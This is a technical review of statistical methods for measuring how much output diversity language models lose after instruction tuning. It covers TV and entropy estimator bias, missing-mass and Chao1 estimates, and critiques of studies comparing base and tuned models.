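Each count on its own is binomial, so an observed frequency has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), where n includes only valid replies. This error is at most 0.035 for n = 200. If 120 of 200 replies are valid, the answer distribution is estimated from 120 draws, and the valid mass gets its own interval around 120/200. Jang and colleagues don't publish the valid mass for their three pairs, so some of the base models' results may be based on fewer than 200 answers.

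The textbook interval, the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. If one answer appears in 200 out of 200 draws, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate probability and keeping the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed frequency p̂:

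[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

When asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o answered 7 in 194 of 200 calls. The Wilson interval for the probability of answering 7 runs from 0.936 to 0.986. For an answer that appears in all 200 calls, the interval runs from 0.981 to 1.

Six of the ten numbers never appeared in those 200 calls, but the model may still be able to produce them. An answer with probability q is absent from all n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. By this *rule of three*, an answer absent from 200 draws may still have a probability as high as 1.5%. The limit applies to one answer chosen in advance. To cover all ten numbers at once, a researcher can divide the 5% by ten, which raises the limit to about 2.6%.

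An answer's absence from 200 of the tuned model's replies is weak evidence that tuning removed it or made it rarer. If the base model gives an answer 1% of the time and the tuned model gives it 0.1% of the time, the chance that it never appears in 200 draws is 13% for the base model and 82% for the tuned model.

A Bayesian alternative treats all the answers together. The researcher starts with a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding α imaginary draws to every answer. After the real draws, the average estimate for answer i is

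(xᵢ + α) / (n + Kα)

The posterior is a distribution over whole answer distributions. A researcher can draw thousands of them, compute the TV or entropy of each and read off an interval for either quantity. The choice of α needs care when the model is concentrated. Setting α = 1 adds ten imaginary draws, which make the model look broader than the observed answers do. The estimate for GPT-4o's 7 becomes 195/210, or 0.929, which is below the entire Wilson interval. With α = 0.1 the estimate is 0.966, close to the observed 0.970. A comparison of siblings should use the same α for both and show that the conclusion holds for another value.

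### Why sampled TV is too high

Even a perfect sampler doesn't reproduce its target exactly in a finite number of draws. TV adds up absolute differences, so answers that appear too often or too rarely both increase it. The expected TV is therefore above zero even when the true distance is zero.

The size of this effect follows from the standard error. When the model samples exactly from the target q, the error in each frequency is roughly normal with standard deviation √(q(a)(1 − q(a))/n). The average absolute value of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up the answers and halving gives

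E[TV] ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) Σ √(q(a)(1 − q(a)))

For K equally likely answers, this simplifies to

E[TV] ≈ √((K − 1)/(2πn))

| Draws | Perfect sampler, 5 equal answers | Perfect sampler, 30 equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With 200 draws and 30 possible answers, an unbiased model could produce a sampled TV of 0.15 from uniform, but with only five answers the same TV would be clear evidence of bias.

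Simulation gives the same null values without the normal approximation, which becomes inaccurate when most answers are expected only once or twice. A program draws n answers from the target, where n is the number of valid replies the model gave, computes their TV from the target, and repeats this 10,000 times. The researcher then compares the model's TV with the mean and 95th percentile of the simulated values. For a fair coin and 200 draws, the mean is 0.03 and the 95th percentile is 0.07. The base Llama's TV of 0.05 is therefore consistent with a fair coin, while the base Mistral's TV of 0.11 is not.

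*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports *excess TV*, the measured TV minus the perfect sampler's average. A perfect sampler therefore averages zero for every target, which makes targets with different numbers of answers easier to compare. But excess TV doesn't estimate the true distance, because the upward bias in measured TV depends on the model's own distribution. For example, if the target gives five answers equal probability, a model that always gives the same one has a true TV of 0.80. Its draws never vary, so its measured TV is also 0.80, and subtracting the perfect sampler's average of 0.06 gives 0.74, which is too low.

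Ansari's check on random integers shows the same problem in real data. The sampled TV of 0.728 was only 0.02 above the exact value. A uniform sampler with the same number of valid replies, about 720, would have an average TV of 0.08. Subtracting that from the sampled TV gives 0.65, which is further from the exact value than the uncorrected figure. The 0.02 gap may also be sampling noise rather than upward bias, because the standard deviation of TV with 720 draws can be as high as 0.019.

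Subtracting the same null from both siblings doesn't change the gap between them, so any bias in the gap remains. In the three pairs, this bias probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the base models are closer to the targets, where the upward bias is greatest, while concentrated tuned models have little of it.

When the target has many rare answers, the bias can reverse the ranking of two models. Arabi and colleagues construct a target that gives one answer 90% of the probability and divides the remaining 10% equally among 64 others. With 64 draws, a model that always gives the common answer has a TV of 0.100, while a perfect sampler has an expected TV of 0.106, so the first model scores slightly better on raw TV despite having lost 64 of its 65 answers.

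Splitting the draws gives a second estimate of TV, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. A researcher can use half of the draws to find the answers that the model gives too often, then use the other half to measure how far their combined frequency exceeds their combined target probability. On average, this excess is no larger than the true TV, and it is smaller if the chosen set isn't the one with the largest difference. The raw estimate is too high on average, so comparing the two indicates how much the bias matters.

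### Entropy is too low

Sampled entropy has the opposite bias. An uneven set of counts looks less spread out than the distribution it came from, and answers that never appear add nothing. Expanding the entropy formula around the true probabilities gives a term that averages to zero, followed by

−½ Σ (p̂(a) − q(a))² / q(a)

The average of (p̂(a) − q(a))² is q(a)(1 − q(a))/n, so the average of the whole term is −(K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of answers the model can give. For 30 equally likely answers and 100 draws, the plug-in estimate is too low by about 0.145 nats on average (3.26 instead of 3.40), which makes the model look as if it had 26 equally likely answers.

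The Miller-Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2n) to the estimate, where m is the number of different answers that appeared. In this example about 29 of the 30 answers would appear, so the correction is 0.14 and removes nearly all of the bias. The correction is less reliable when many answers are rare. When asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave only 15 different numbers. The correction is 14/400, or 0.035, whether the other 85 numbers are impossible or just unlikely.

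The uncorrected entropy estimate has no bias for a model that always gives the same answer, but it can be much too low for a model that spreads its probability over many answers. The uncorrected gap between a broad base model and its narrow sibling is therefore too small, as it is with TV. An uncorrected estimate from 200 draws also can't exceed log 200, or 5.3 nats, which is a serious limit when nobody can list the possible answers.

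### Which part of the training increased the distance?

The three pairs have the same problem as the game study. Each base model received three worked examples before the question, while each tuned model received only the question in its chat template. Jang and colleagues ran three more tests, one of which removed this difference.

They first measured OLMo-2, an earlier Ai2 family, after each stage of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

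| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Mean TV from target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | +0.031 |

Each number is a mean over the same five targets with 200 calls each. Jang and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic, but the last step may be too small to separate from chance. Arabi and colleagues prove a limit that helps here. Changing one draw can move the sampled TV by at most 1/n, and it follows that the variance is at most 1/(4n). For the difference between two five-target means, the standard error is then at most

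√(2 × 1/(4 × 200 × 5)) = 0.022

The SFT and DPO steps are about four times this upper limit on the standard error, but the last step, reinforcement learning, is only 1.4 times the limit. The true standard error is probably smaller, since a concentrated model varies less. If a model gave answers from its overproduced set 85% of the time on every target, the standard error would be 0.016 and the last step would be 1.9 standard errors. So we can't tell from these data whether reinforcement learning increased the distance. The second seed gave the same order of checkpoints, but it would have put the last two in that order about half the time even if reinforcement learning had no effect. With about 420 calls per target, a step of this size would be two standard errors even in the worst case.

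As with Olmo 3, the stages are cumulative, so the table can't show what DPO would do to a base model.

The second test was whether any long period of further training would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base as the tuned Qwen model and is trained on trillions more tokens of text other than instructions. Its mean TV was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base and 0.540 for the tuned model. The small improvement over the base could be chance, but nothing suggests that the extra training did harm.

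For the third test, Jang and colleagues changed the weights gradually. They took the difference between a tuned model's parameters and its base model's, multiplied it by α and added it to the base:

θ(α) = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base)

α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 moves the weights 25% past the tuned model in the same direction. Every version received the base model's three-example prompt, so only the weights differed.

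| α | OLMo-2, base to SFT: mean TV | Qwen2.5, base to tuned: mean TV | Qwen2.5: average probability of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 | 0.85 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 | 0.95 |

This is the strongest evidence that the change in weights matters, because it holds the prompt fixed. The tuned Qwen model has a TV of 0.459 when given the base model's prompt and 0.540 when given its chat template, so the format accounts for roughly a quarter of the 0.34 gap in the main comparison. For OLMo-2 after SFT, the two formats gave almost the same TV, 0.317 and 0.321.

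It would help to also test a random weight change of the same size. Without this control, the test can't fully rule out that any large change to the weights makes a model a worse sampler, although the Coder result makes this less likely.

None of these tests shows how common the effect is across model families. That would require testing more pairs, because more calls only reduce the uncertainty about one pair. With three families, the two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 2 × (½)³, or 0.25, even if all three agree. Adding OLMo-2 as a fourth family would lower the minimum to 0.125, and six families would have to agree for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The evidence from Ansari's fifteen pairs and the study by West and Potts therefore matters more for the general claim than another thousand calls to these three pairs.

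### A gap that temperature can't close

Jang and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind GPT-4o's repeated answers. On the 70/30 target, the leading option's logit was 14.75 nats higher than the other's. That gives odds of e^14.75, or about 2.5 million to 1, which explains the 200 identical answers. Without any instruction about proportions, the difference was 6.5 nats, or about 665 to 1, so stating the 70/30 target made the output more extreme.

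At a temperature T, the odds between two options are e^(gap/T). To produce 70/30, they must equal 7/3, so

T = 14.75 / log(7/3) = 17.4

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,600 to 1 between the two options. A temperature of 17.4 would also shift most of the probability to invalid answers. If 100,000 other tokens each had a logit 30 nats below the top token's, only about one reply in 12,000 would begin with either option.

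These numbers describe one commercial model with no public base, so they don't show what tuning did. The open models are less extreme. In the experiment with scaled weights, the tuned Qwen model's most likely option had an average probability of 0.85. For two options, 85% to 15% is a gap of only 1.7 nats, and a temperature of about 2 would turn it into 70/30. Newer commercial models also vary, with a mean TV on the five targets of 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29 for GPT-5.4. The paper's claim that tuned models collapse to a single output is too strong for GPT-5.4, whose most frequent number from 1 to 100 appeared in only 11% of calls.

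Asking GPT-4o to follow a sampling procedure didn't help much either. In one condition, it had to write down a random number u between 0 and 1 and choose A if u was below 0.7. The model applied the rule correctly, but its numbers weren't random. In 200 attempts, every u was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose A every time. Six other changes to the prompt, including a warning about the bias and 20 example draws, left the mean TV between 0.43 and 0.52.

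### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

GPT-4o did far better when it gave the whole distribution in one reply. When asked for a list of 20 draws, or for the probability of each option, it came within 0.05 of every target, with a mean TV of 0.03. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but can't use it in separate calls.

Results on these targets are little evidence that the model knows the distribution, since the prompt already contains the percentages and the model only has to repeat them. The survey experiment is a better test because the prompt contained no target. It used 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys. GPT-4o either answered each question as 100 different personas or estimated the overall distribution in a single call. The mean TV from the real respondents was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the estimate.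 With 100 replies and five options, sampling error can add only about 0.08, so it can't explain the difference.

The entries in a list of 20 draws are not independent, so standard intervals for the 200 entries would be meaningless. Ten lists for five equal options contained each option exactly 40 times in total, which gives a TV of zero. A perfect sampler would do this less than once in 28,000 tries, and its average TV would be 0.06. The items also came in nearly the same order in every list, and coin flips tended to alternate. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the mean TV returned to the level of ordinary calls.

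Asking for a list instead of making separate calls can reverse the ranking of the siblings, as in West and Potts's ten-number task. With separate calls, the mean TV was 0.19 for the base Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 for its tuned sibling. With lists of 20, it was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the tuned one.

The wording of the prompt also affects the distribution. In a smaller test, 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona raised the average entropy from 0.15 to 0.56 nats, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A model that strongly favours one answer under one wording can therefore favour a different answer under another. Averaging over wordings is a legitimate way to measure how varied the output is in use, but the base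 model's prompts then need the same variations.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) get more varied output by asking the model for several responses, with a probability for each, instead of one response. They attribute the loss of variety after preference tuning to people rating familiar text more highly than equally good but less typical text.

Other researchers found Verbalized Sampling about as good as simpler requests for the whole distribution, though it may be weaker in small models. On the 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues measured a TV of 0.23 for Verbalized Sampling and 0.22 for their own single-call estimate (p = 0.14). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 93% for the plain request and 78% for the original Verbalized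 Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

Arabi and colleagues tried Verbalized Sampling on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With one list per target, most lists were unusable. Pooling ten lists lowered the median excess TV only from 0.589 to 0.518. They say the method's developers tested it on commercial models and on open models with at least 70 billion parameters, and reported larger gains for larger models, so the failure at 1.5 billion parameters doesn't contradict the developers' results.

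### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues trained the model to change its probabilities directly. Before this training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model could name the right distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of targets in five of six families, but it sampled badly. When the prompt set the probability of heads at 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. It spread its probability too widely, so a large TV from a stated target doesn't by itself mean that a model is narrow.

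They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of replies to one prompt and makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Giving every reply in a group the same score for how well the group matches the target teaches the model nothing, because no reply is then above average. Arabi and colleagues instead reward each reply according to how rare its answer is among the others:

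Aᵢ = 2 (q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

Here q(xᵢ) is the target probability of the answer in reply i, and p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is its frequency among the other replies in the group. Suppose the target is 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and the group's six replies are a, a, a, b, c and one invalid reply. For each a, two of the other five replies are also a, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. The reward is 0.6 for b, 0.4 for c and 0 for the invalid reply. The average reward is 0.27, so training makes b and c more likely and a and the invalid reply less likely.

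Training used 80 targets from five families of distributions, with replies in groups of 64, and took about one hour on one graphics card. The comparison method, supervised cross-entropy, trains the model directly on the target probabilities. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| | Untrained | Supervised cross-entropy | Reward for rare answers |
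|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess TV, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Median excess TV, same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Median excess TV, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The first two rows leave out one family with many rare outcomes. Supervised training fits familiar distributions better, but here it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Part of that damage came from the training settings, which Arabi and colleagues didn't adjust to protect those abilities. Unlike their own method, the supervised training also had no KL term to keep the model near its starting point.

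Excess TV is an imperfect scale, so exact TV on 27 targets with at most 12 answers provides a useful check. Its median fell from 0.37 to 0.09, so the improvement isn't a product of sampling error or the subtraction. But on the new families, 64% of the original excess TV remained, and the trained model gave heads a probability of 0.041 for a coin whose target was 0.005, about eight times the correct value.

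In a separate training run on survey answers and draws from an urn, median excess TV fell from 0.26 to 0.03 on survey questions the model hadn't seen. It fell from 0.48 to 0.15 on a book-preference task that wasn't part of the training. The model's MMLU score dropped by 2.1 points.

Training for variety alone made the match worse. When Arabi and colleagues rewarded valid answers and high entropy without reference to the target, median excess TV on the training targets rose from 0.477 to 0.663. They tested no base model, so it's unclear whether the successful training restored a spread that tuning had removed or taught the model something the base model couldn't do either.

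## TruthfulQA with ten draws per question: when the valid answers cannot be listed

The researchers knew every valid answer in advance for the random integers, game decisions and stated targets, but most questions have too many valid answers to list. "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" has many, and each can be worded in many ways, so a researcher has to decide which replies give the same answer and estimate how many valid answers the draws missed.

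Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared Qwen3-14B-Base with its tuned sibling, Qwen3-14B, on the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For each question, Liu drew ten replies from each model at a temperature of 1 and grouped replies whose text overlapped enough.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups in ten replies | 9.26 | 3.58 |
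| Questions with all ten replies in one group | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Average plug-in entropy of the groups, in nats | 2.158 | 0.832 |

Liu is mainly interested in detecting errors. Some methods treat disagreement among a model's replies as a sign that it may be wrong, so they get no signal when all ten replies agree.

The two models used the same 4-bit format, but the paper doesn't give the prompt for either one, so the gap may include an effect of prompt format. Liu writes that the base model's replies were meaningful, not random text, but doesn't report how many answered the question. In a related test, Liu sent three Mistral checkpoints, including the base, through a chat interface, so the Qwen base model may also have received its questions that way.

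Liu cut replies off after 40 tokens, which in Qwen3's default mode would leave little more than the start of its reasoning. In a separate test of reply length, Liu turned reasoning off and got a similar result at 40 tokens (3.02 groups, on 50 questions), so reasoning was probably off in the main comparison too.

### When two replies count as the same answer

Liu's rule uses the Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of neighbouring character pairs in two replies, then

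J = (pairs in both A and B) / (pairs in A or B)

Two replies go into the same group if their J is at least 0.4. Groups also merge through chains, so two dissimilar replies end up together if a third is similar enough to both.

Two invented pairs of replies show how this can go wrong. The table also gives the similarity for pairs of neighbouring words.

| Replies | J, character pairs | J, word pairs |
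|---|---|---|
| "The seeds pass through your digestive system" and "Watermelon seeds pass through your body unharmed" | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| "The seeds will grow in your stomach" and "The seeds will not grow in your stomach" | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The replies in the first row give the same answer, but the word-pair rule would separate them and the character-pair rule barely merges them. The replies in the second row contradict each other, yet both rules merge them.

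Although the paper defines the rule with character pairs, some of its results fit word pairs better. English uses only a few hundred character pairs often, so long replies share most of them and should merge more easily than short ones. Liu found the opposite when the tuned Qwen model answered 50 questions under three length limits:

| Limit | Average length | Average groups in ten replies | Questions with one group |
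|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 26.9 words | 3.02 | 32% |
| 100 tokens | 68.8 words | 7.46 | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 115.2 words | 8.30 | 8% |

The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct conflict as well. At a cutoff of 0.4, the answers formed a single group for 1.0% of 200 questions. In another test, at a cutoff of 0.6, they did so for 63.3% of 30 questions. The stricter cutoff of 0.6 can only split groups, so it should not raise the share of questions with a single group, and the two results can hardly have come from the same rule and settings.

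Whichever rule Liu used, the length test shows that the number of groups depends heavily on wording. The tuned model's weights didn't change between the rows, yet its count rose from 3.02 to 8.30, close to the base model's 9.26 in the main comparison. Longer replies leave more room to phrase the same answer differently. A base model that rambles after answering would gain groups this way too. For the base model, Liu reports only that almost no question had a single group at any length, so the gap between the two models' group counts at 200 tokens is unknown.

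### Grouping by meaning

One way to group by meaning is to merge replies whose meaning vectors, as used in the studies of semantic diversity, have a high enough cosine similarity. Another uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. Two replies count as the same answer if each implies the other. Liu tried both on the tuned model's replies to 200 questions, with three sizes of entailment model:

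| Grouping rule | Questions with one group | Average groups |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Entailment, 70 million parameters | 6.5% | 5.42 |
| Entailment, 184 million parameters | 6.0% | 5.44 |
| Entailment, 435 million parameters | 9.0% | 4.68 |
| Vectors, cosine at least 0.70 | 95.5% | |
| Vectors, cosine at least 0.85 | 71.5% | |
| Vectors, cosine at least 0.95 | 18.0% | |

The share of questions on which the model seems to have only one answer runs from 6% to 95.5%, depending on the rule used to group replies. The entailment model tends to split replies into too many groups. If one reply says that the seeds pass through harmlessly and another adds that they contain fibre, the second implies the first but not the other way round, so the two are counted as different answers. On 30 questions where the vectors had placed all the replies in a single group, the entailment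 model classified only 19% of the pairs as equivalent.

Grouping replies by their vectors can merge too many of them, and two vector models may disagree about which questions get varied replies. Liu compared two models on 50 questions. At a cutoff of 0.85, one put all the replies in a single group for 78% of the questions and the other did so for 92%, but the correlation between their group counts was only 0.033. This is more of a warning for measurement, because the models hardly agree on which questions get varied replies, although Liu takes the result as two independent confirmations that the replies are uniform.

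All of Liu's comparisons between base and tuned models use text overlap, so the paper doesn't show how much the models' answers differ in meaning.

### Auditing the rule by hand

Before relying on a grouping rule, a researcher can check it against human judgement. The researcher first writes down what counts as a different answer, for example whether "harmless" and "harmless unless you eat a lot" are one answer or two. For each model, the researcher then picks at random about 50 pairs of replies that the rule merged and 50 that it separated, shuffles them, and asks two people to mark each pair as the same answer or not. These two people shouldn't know which model wrote the replies or whether the rule merged them.

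This gives a rate of wrong merges and a rate of wrong splits for each sibling. If the rule wrongly splits 5% of the tuned model's separated pairs and 40% of the base model's, much of the gap between the siblings comes from the rule. Even if fifty decisions in a row are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

Answers that appear only once deserve a separate check because the estimators below depend on them. The readers should compare each one with all the other replies to the question and mark any that reword another reply or don't answer the question. Checking whether an answer is true requires a separate correctness filter.

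### What ten draws cannot show

Ten replies can form at most ten groups, even with a perfect grouping rule, so their plug-in entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.303 nats. With 200 draws, the limit is ln 200. The base model's average of 2.158 nats is 94% of the ten-draw limit. The table shows the average plug-in entropy that ten draws would give for a model with equally likely answers.

| Answers the model can give | Groups in ten draws | True entropy | Plug-in entropy from ten draws |
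|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.77 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 8.03 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 9.15 | 3.91 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 9.56 | 4.61 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.96 | 6.91 | 2.30 |

With ten draws, a model with 1,000 answers looks almost the same as one with 100. The base model's average of 9.26 groups would fit about 58 equally likely answers per question, but the number could be far higher on some questions. That average leaves about 148 groups missing from a possible 2,000, and the two questions with a single group account for 18 of them. Even if every other question that fell short missed only one group, at least 67 questions must have had ten replies in ten separate groups, and on those the draws put no upper limit on the number of answers.

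So the ceiling makes the gap between the two models look too small, while splitting by wording and rambling makes it look too large. Nobody has measured either effect for this pair, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

The ceiling also affects Liu's claim that DPO, not SFT, drives the narrowing. The claim rests on two other sets of checkpoints, with the same 200 questions and ten draws each:

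| | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, from Mistral-7B: average groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Zephyr: questions with one group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3, from Llama-3.1-8B: average groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| Tulu 3: questions with one group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Zephyr's final stage is DPO, and Tulu 3's is DPO followed by reinforcement learning. In the Zephyr line, SFT and DPO each lower the average number of groups by about 0.6. If the answers were equally likely, the averages for the base, SFT and DPO models would correspond to about 60, 30 and 20 answers, so SFT would have reduced the number of answers more than DPO did. Liu's conclusion depends on the number of questions with a single group, which rose from 0 to 3 at SFT and then to 8 at DPO. In the Tulu 3 line, the average number of groups rose after SFT.

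### Estimating the answers that have not appeared

Statisticians have long faced this problem when counting species or the words an author knows. Suppose ten draws on one question give these counts:

- The base model gives one answer twice and eight others once each. This is close to Liu's average for the base model, with nine groups and an entropy of 2.16.
- The tuned model gives one answer six times, one twice and two once each.

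*Missing mass* is the total probability of all the answers that haven't appeared yet. If f₁ is the number of answers seen exactly once (singletons) and n is the number of draws, the Good-Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

This works because a draw's answer is missing from the other nine only if it is a singleton. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often a draw gives a new answer. The estimate is 8/10 for the base model and 2/10 for the tuned one.

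*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) gives the bias of this estimate as Σ p(a)²(1 − p(a))ⁿ⁻¹, summed over all answers. With ten draws, the estimate is too high by at most 0.039 on average. This limit holds without a list of answers or any assumption about their probabilities, but it requires independent draws from an unchanging distribution and a correct grouping of the answers.

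Chao1 estimates the number of answers instead. With S answers seen and f₂ of them seen exactly twice, its plain form is

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose all K answers are rare and each has an expected count of λ. By the Poisson formula, about Ke^(−λ) answers appear zero times, Kλe^(−λ) once and Kλ²e^(−λ)/2 twice. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice gives Ke^(−λ), the number not seen. If the answers differ in probability, the number not seen is higher than this calculation gives, so Chao1 estimates a lower bound.

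The plain form fails when no answer appears exactly twice. The bias-corrected form avoids this:

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to estimate how many useful prompt fragments its search for better prompts has missed. The formula in its main text, f₁²/2f₂, leaves out S, so it gives only the number of unseen fragments.

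| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers seen in ten draws | 9 | 4 |
| Good-Turing missing mass | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chao1, plain | 41 | 6 |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | 23 | 4.5 |

The two forms of Chao1 nearly agree for the tuned model but differ by 18 answers for the base model, mostly because its f₂ is only 1. Chao1 also has a ceiling. If all ten replies are different, the bias-corrected form gives 10 + (10 × 9)/2 = 55, whether the model has 100 answers or a million.

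Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, asked a language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The replies had six meanings: Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Good-Turing gives a missing mass of 3/15, or 0.20, close to the 0.21 in the population they assumed. This agreement is weak support for Good-Turing because the assumed population gives Saudi Arabia a probability of only 22%, so eight or more such replies in fifteen would occur less than 1% of the time. Chao1 gives a lower bound of 2.25 unseen meanings, far below the 21 in the same population.

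They also propose a correction that moves the missing-mass estimate towards 0.5 when singletons make up much of the observed probability. With their settings, it would lower the base model's estimate from 0.80 to no less than 0.79, and it can't make up for having only ten draws.

Grouping errors matter more. Suppose a reader finds that three of the base model's eight singletons are rewordings of the answer that appeared twice, and that a fourth is rambling. Nine valid replies remain, with counts of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The estimated missing mass falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the bias-corrected Chao1 estimate falls from 23 answers to 11.

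### Intervals for the missing mass

No exact confidence interval for missing mass is known. Chang and colleagues compared several approximate ones in simulations and recommend choosing between two, based on

ŝ = √(f₁ + 2f₂)

If ŝ is at least 2, the 95% interval is f₁/n ± 1.96 ŝ/n, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If ŝ is below 2, an interval based on the Poisson distribution replaces it. In simulations with equally likely answers, this combination covered the true value at least as often as either interval alone. The threshold of 2 came from trial and error. Both intervals rely on large-sample theory, so they are only rough at ten draws.

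For the base model, ŝ is 3.16 and the interval runs from 0.18 to 1. For the tuned model, ŝ is exactly 2 and the interval runs from 0 to 0.59. The difference of 0.6 between the estimates is only about 1.6 standard errors, so ten draws on one question suggest which model is broader but aren't conclusive. Averaging over 200 such questions reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.03. Ten draws per question are therefore enough to rank the two models reliably across a benchmark, but not to count the base model's answers to any one question.

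If all ten answers agree, there are no singletons and the Poisson interval runs from 0 to 0.37. A model that gives some other answer 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of producing ten identical answers, so the tuned model probably has other answers to some of the 28.5% of questions on which it seems to have only one.

### Comparing unequal numbers of draws

Counts of different answers aren't comparable when one model has more valid replies than the other, such as ten against five. The share of single-group questions also depends on the number of draws. For the tuned Qwen model on 790 questions, Liu found that this share was 46.3% with three draws and 40.0% with ten.

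*Rarefaction* reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. Instead of discarding replies at random, it computes the average number of answers in all possible subsets of m replies. If answer i appeared nᵢ times in n replies, then

S(m) = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m)]

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m replies out of n, and C(n − nᵢ, m) is the number of those choices that miss answer i. In the worked example, reducing both models to five replies gives 4.78 answers for the base model and 2.78 for the tuned one. With all ten replies, the base model gave 9 answers and the tuned one gave 4. The ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.25, so a report of "twice as many answers" is hard to interpret without the number of draws. Plotting S(m) for both models shows whether either curve is levelling off.

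Rarefaction doesn't estimate anything beyond the sample, so it is safer than Chao1 at ten draws. It can still understate the gap between the models, because the base model's curve is close to the maximum of m distinct answers at every subsample size m.

### Correcting the entropy

The Miller-Madow correction can't do much when most answers are unseen. The Chao-Shen estimator uses the missing mass instead. With c = 1 − f₁/n and p̂ for an answer's observed frequency, it is

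H = − Σ c p̂ log(c p̂) / [1 − (1 − c p̂)ⁿ]

Multiplying by c shrinks the observed frequencies to leave some probability for unseen answers. The denominator is the estimated chance that an answer with this probability appears at least once in the sample. Dividing by it gives rare observed answers more weight, to account for similarly rare answers that weren't drawn.

| Entropy estimate from ten draws, in nats | Base | Tuned |
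|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Miller-Madow | 2.56 | 1.24 |
| Chao-Shen | 3.81 | 1.42 |

Changing only the estimator more than doubles the gap between the two models, from 1.1 to 2.4 nats. If all ten replies are different, c is 0 and the Chao-Shen formula is undefined, which would happen on at least a third of the base model's questions.

Recent papers report conflicting results for the Chao-Shen estimator. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, tested six methods on distributions with 1,000 possible outcomes. When there were fewer draws than outcomes, Chao-Shen, their own method and one based on linear programming did clearly better than plug-in and Miller-Madow. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, cite earlier work in which Chao-Shen did poorly when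 there were few draws compared with the number of answers. Bastos and Montalvão tested no sample smaller than 100, so their result doesn't settle which estimator to use with ten draws.

Hashino and Tsukuda let the number of answers be unlimited. Their model reserves this much probability for unseen answers:

(α + Sd) / (n + α)

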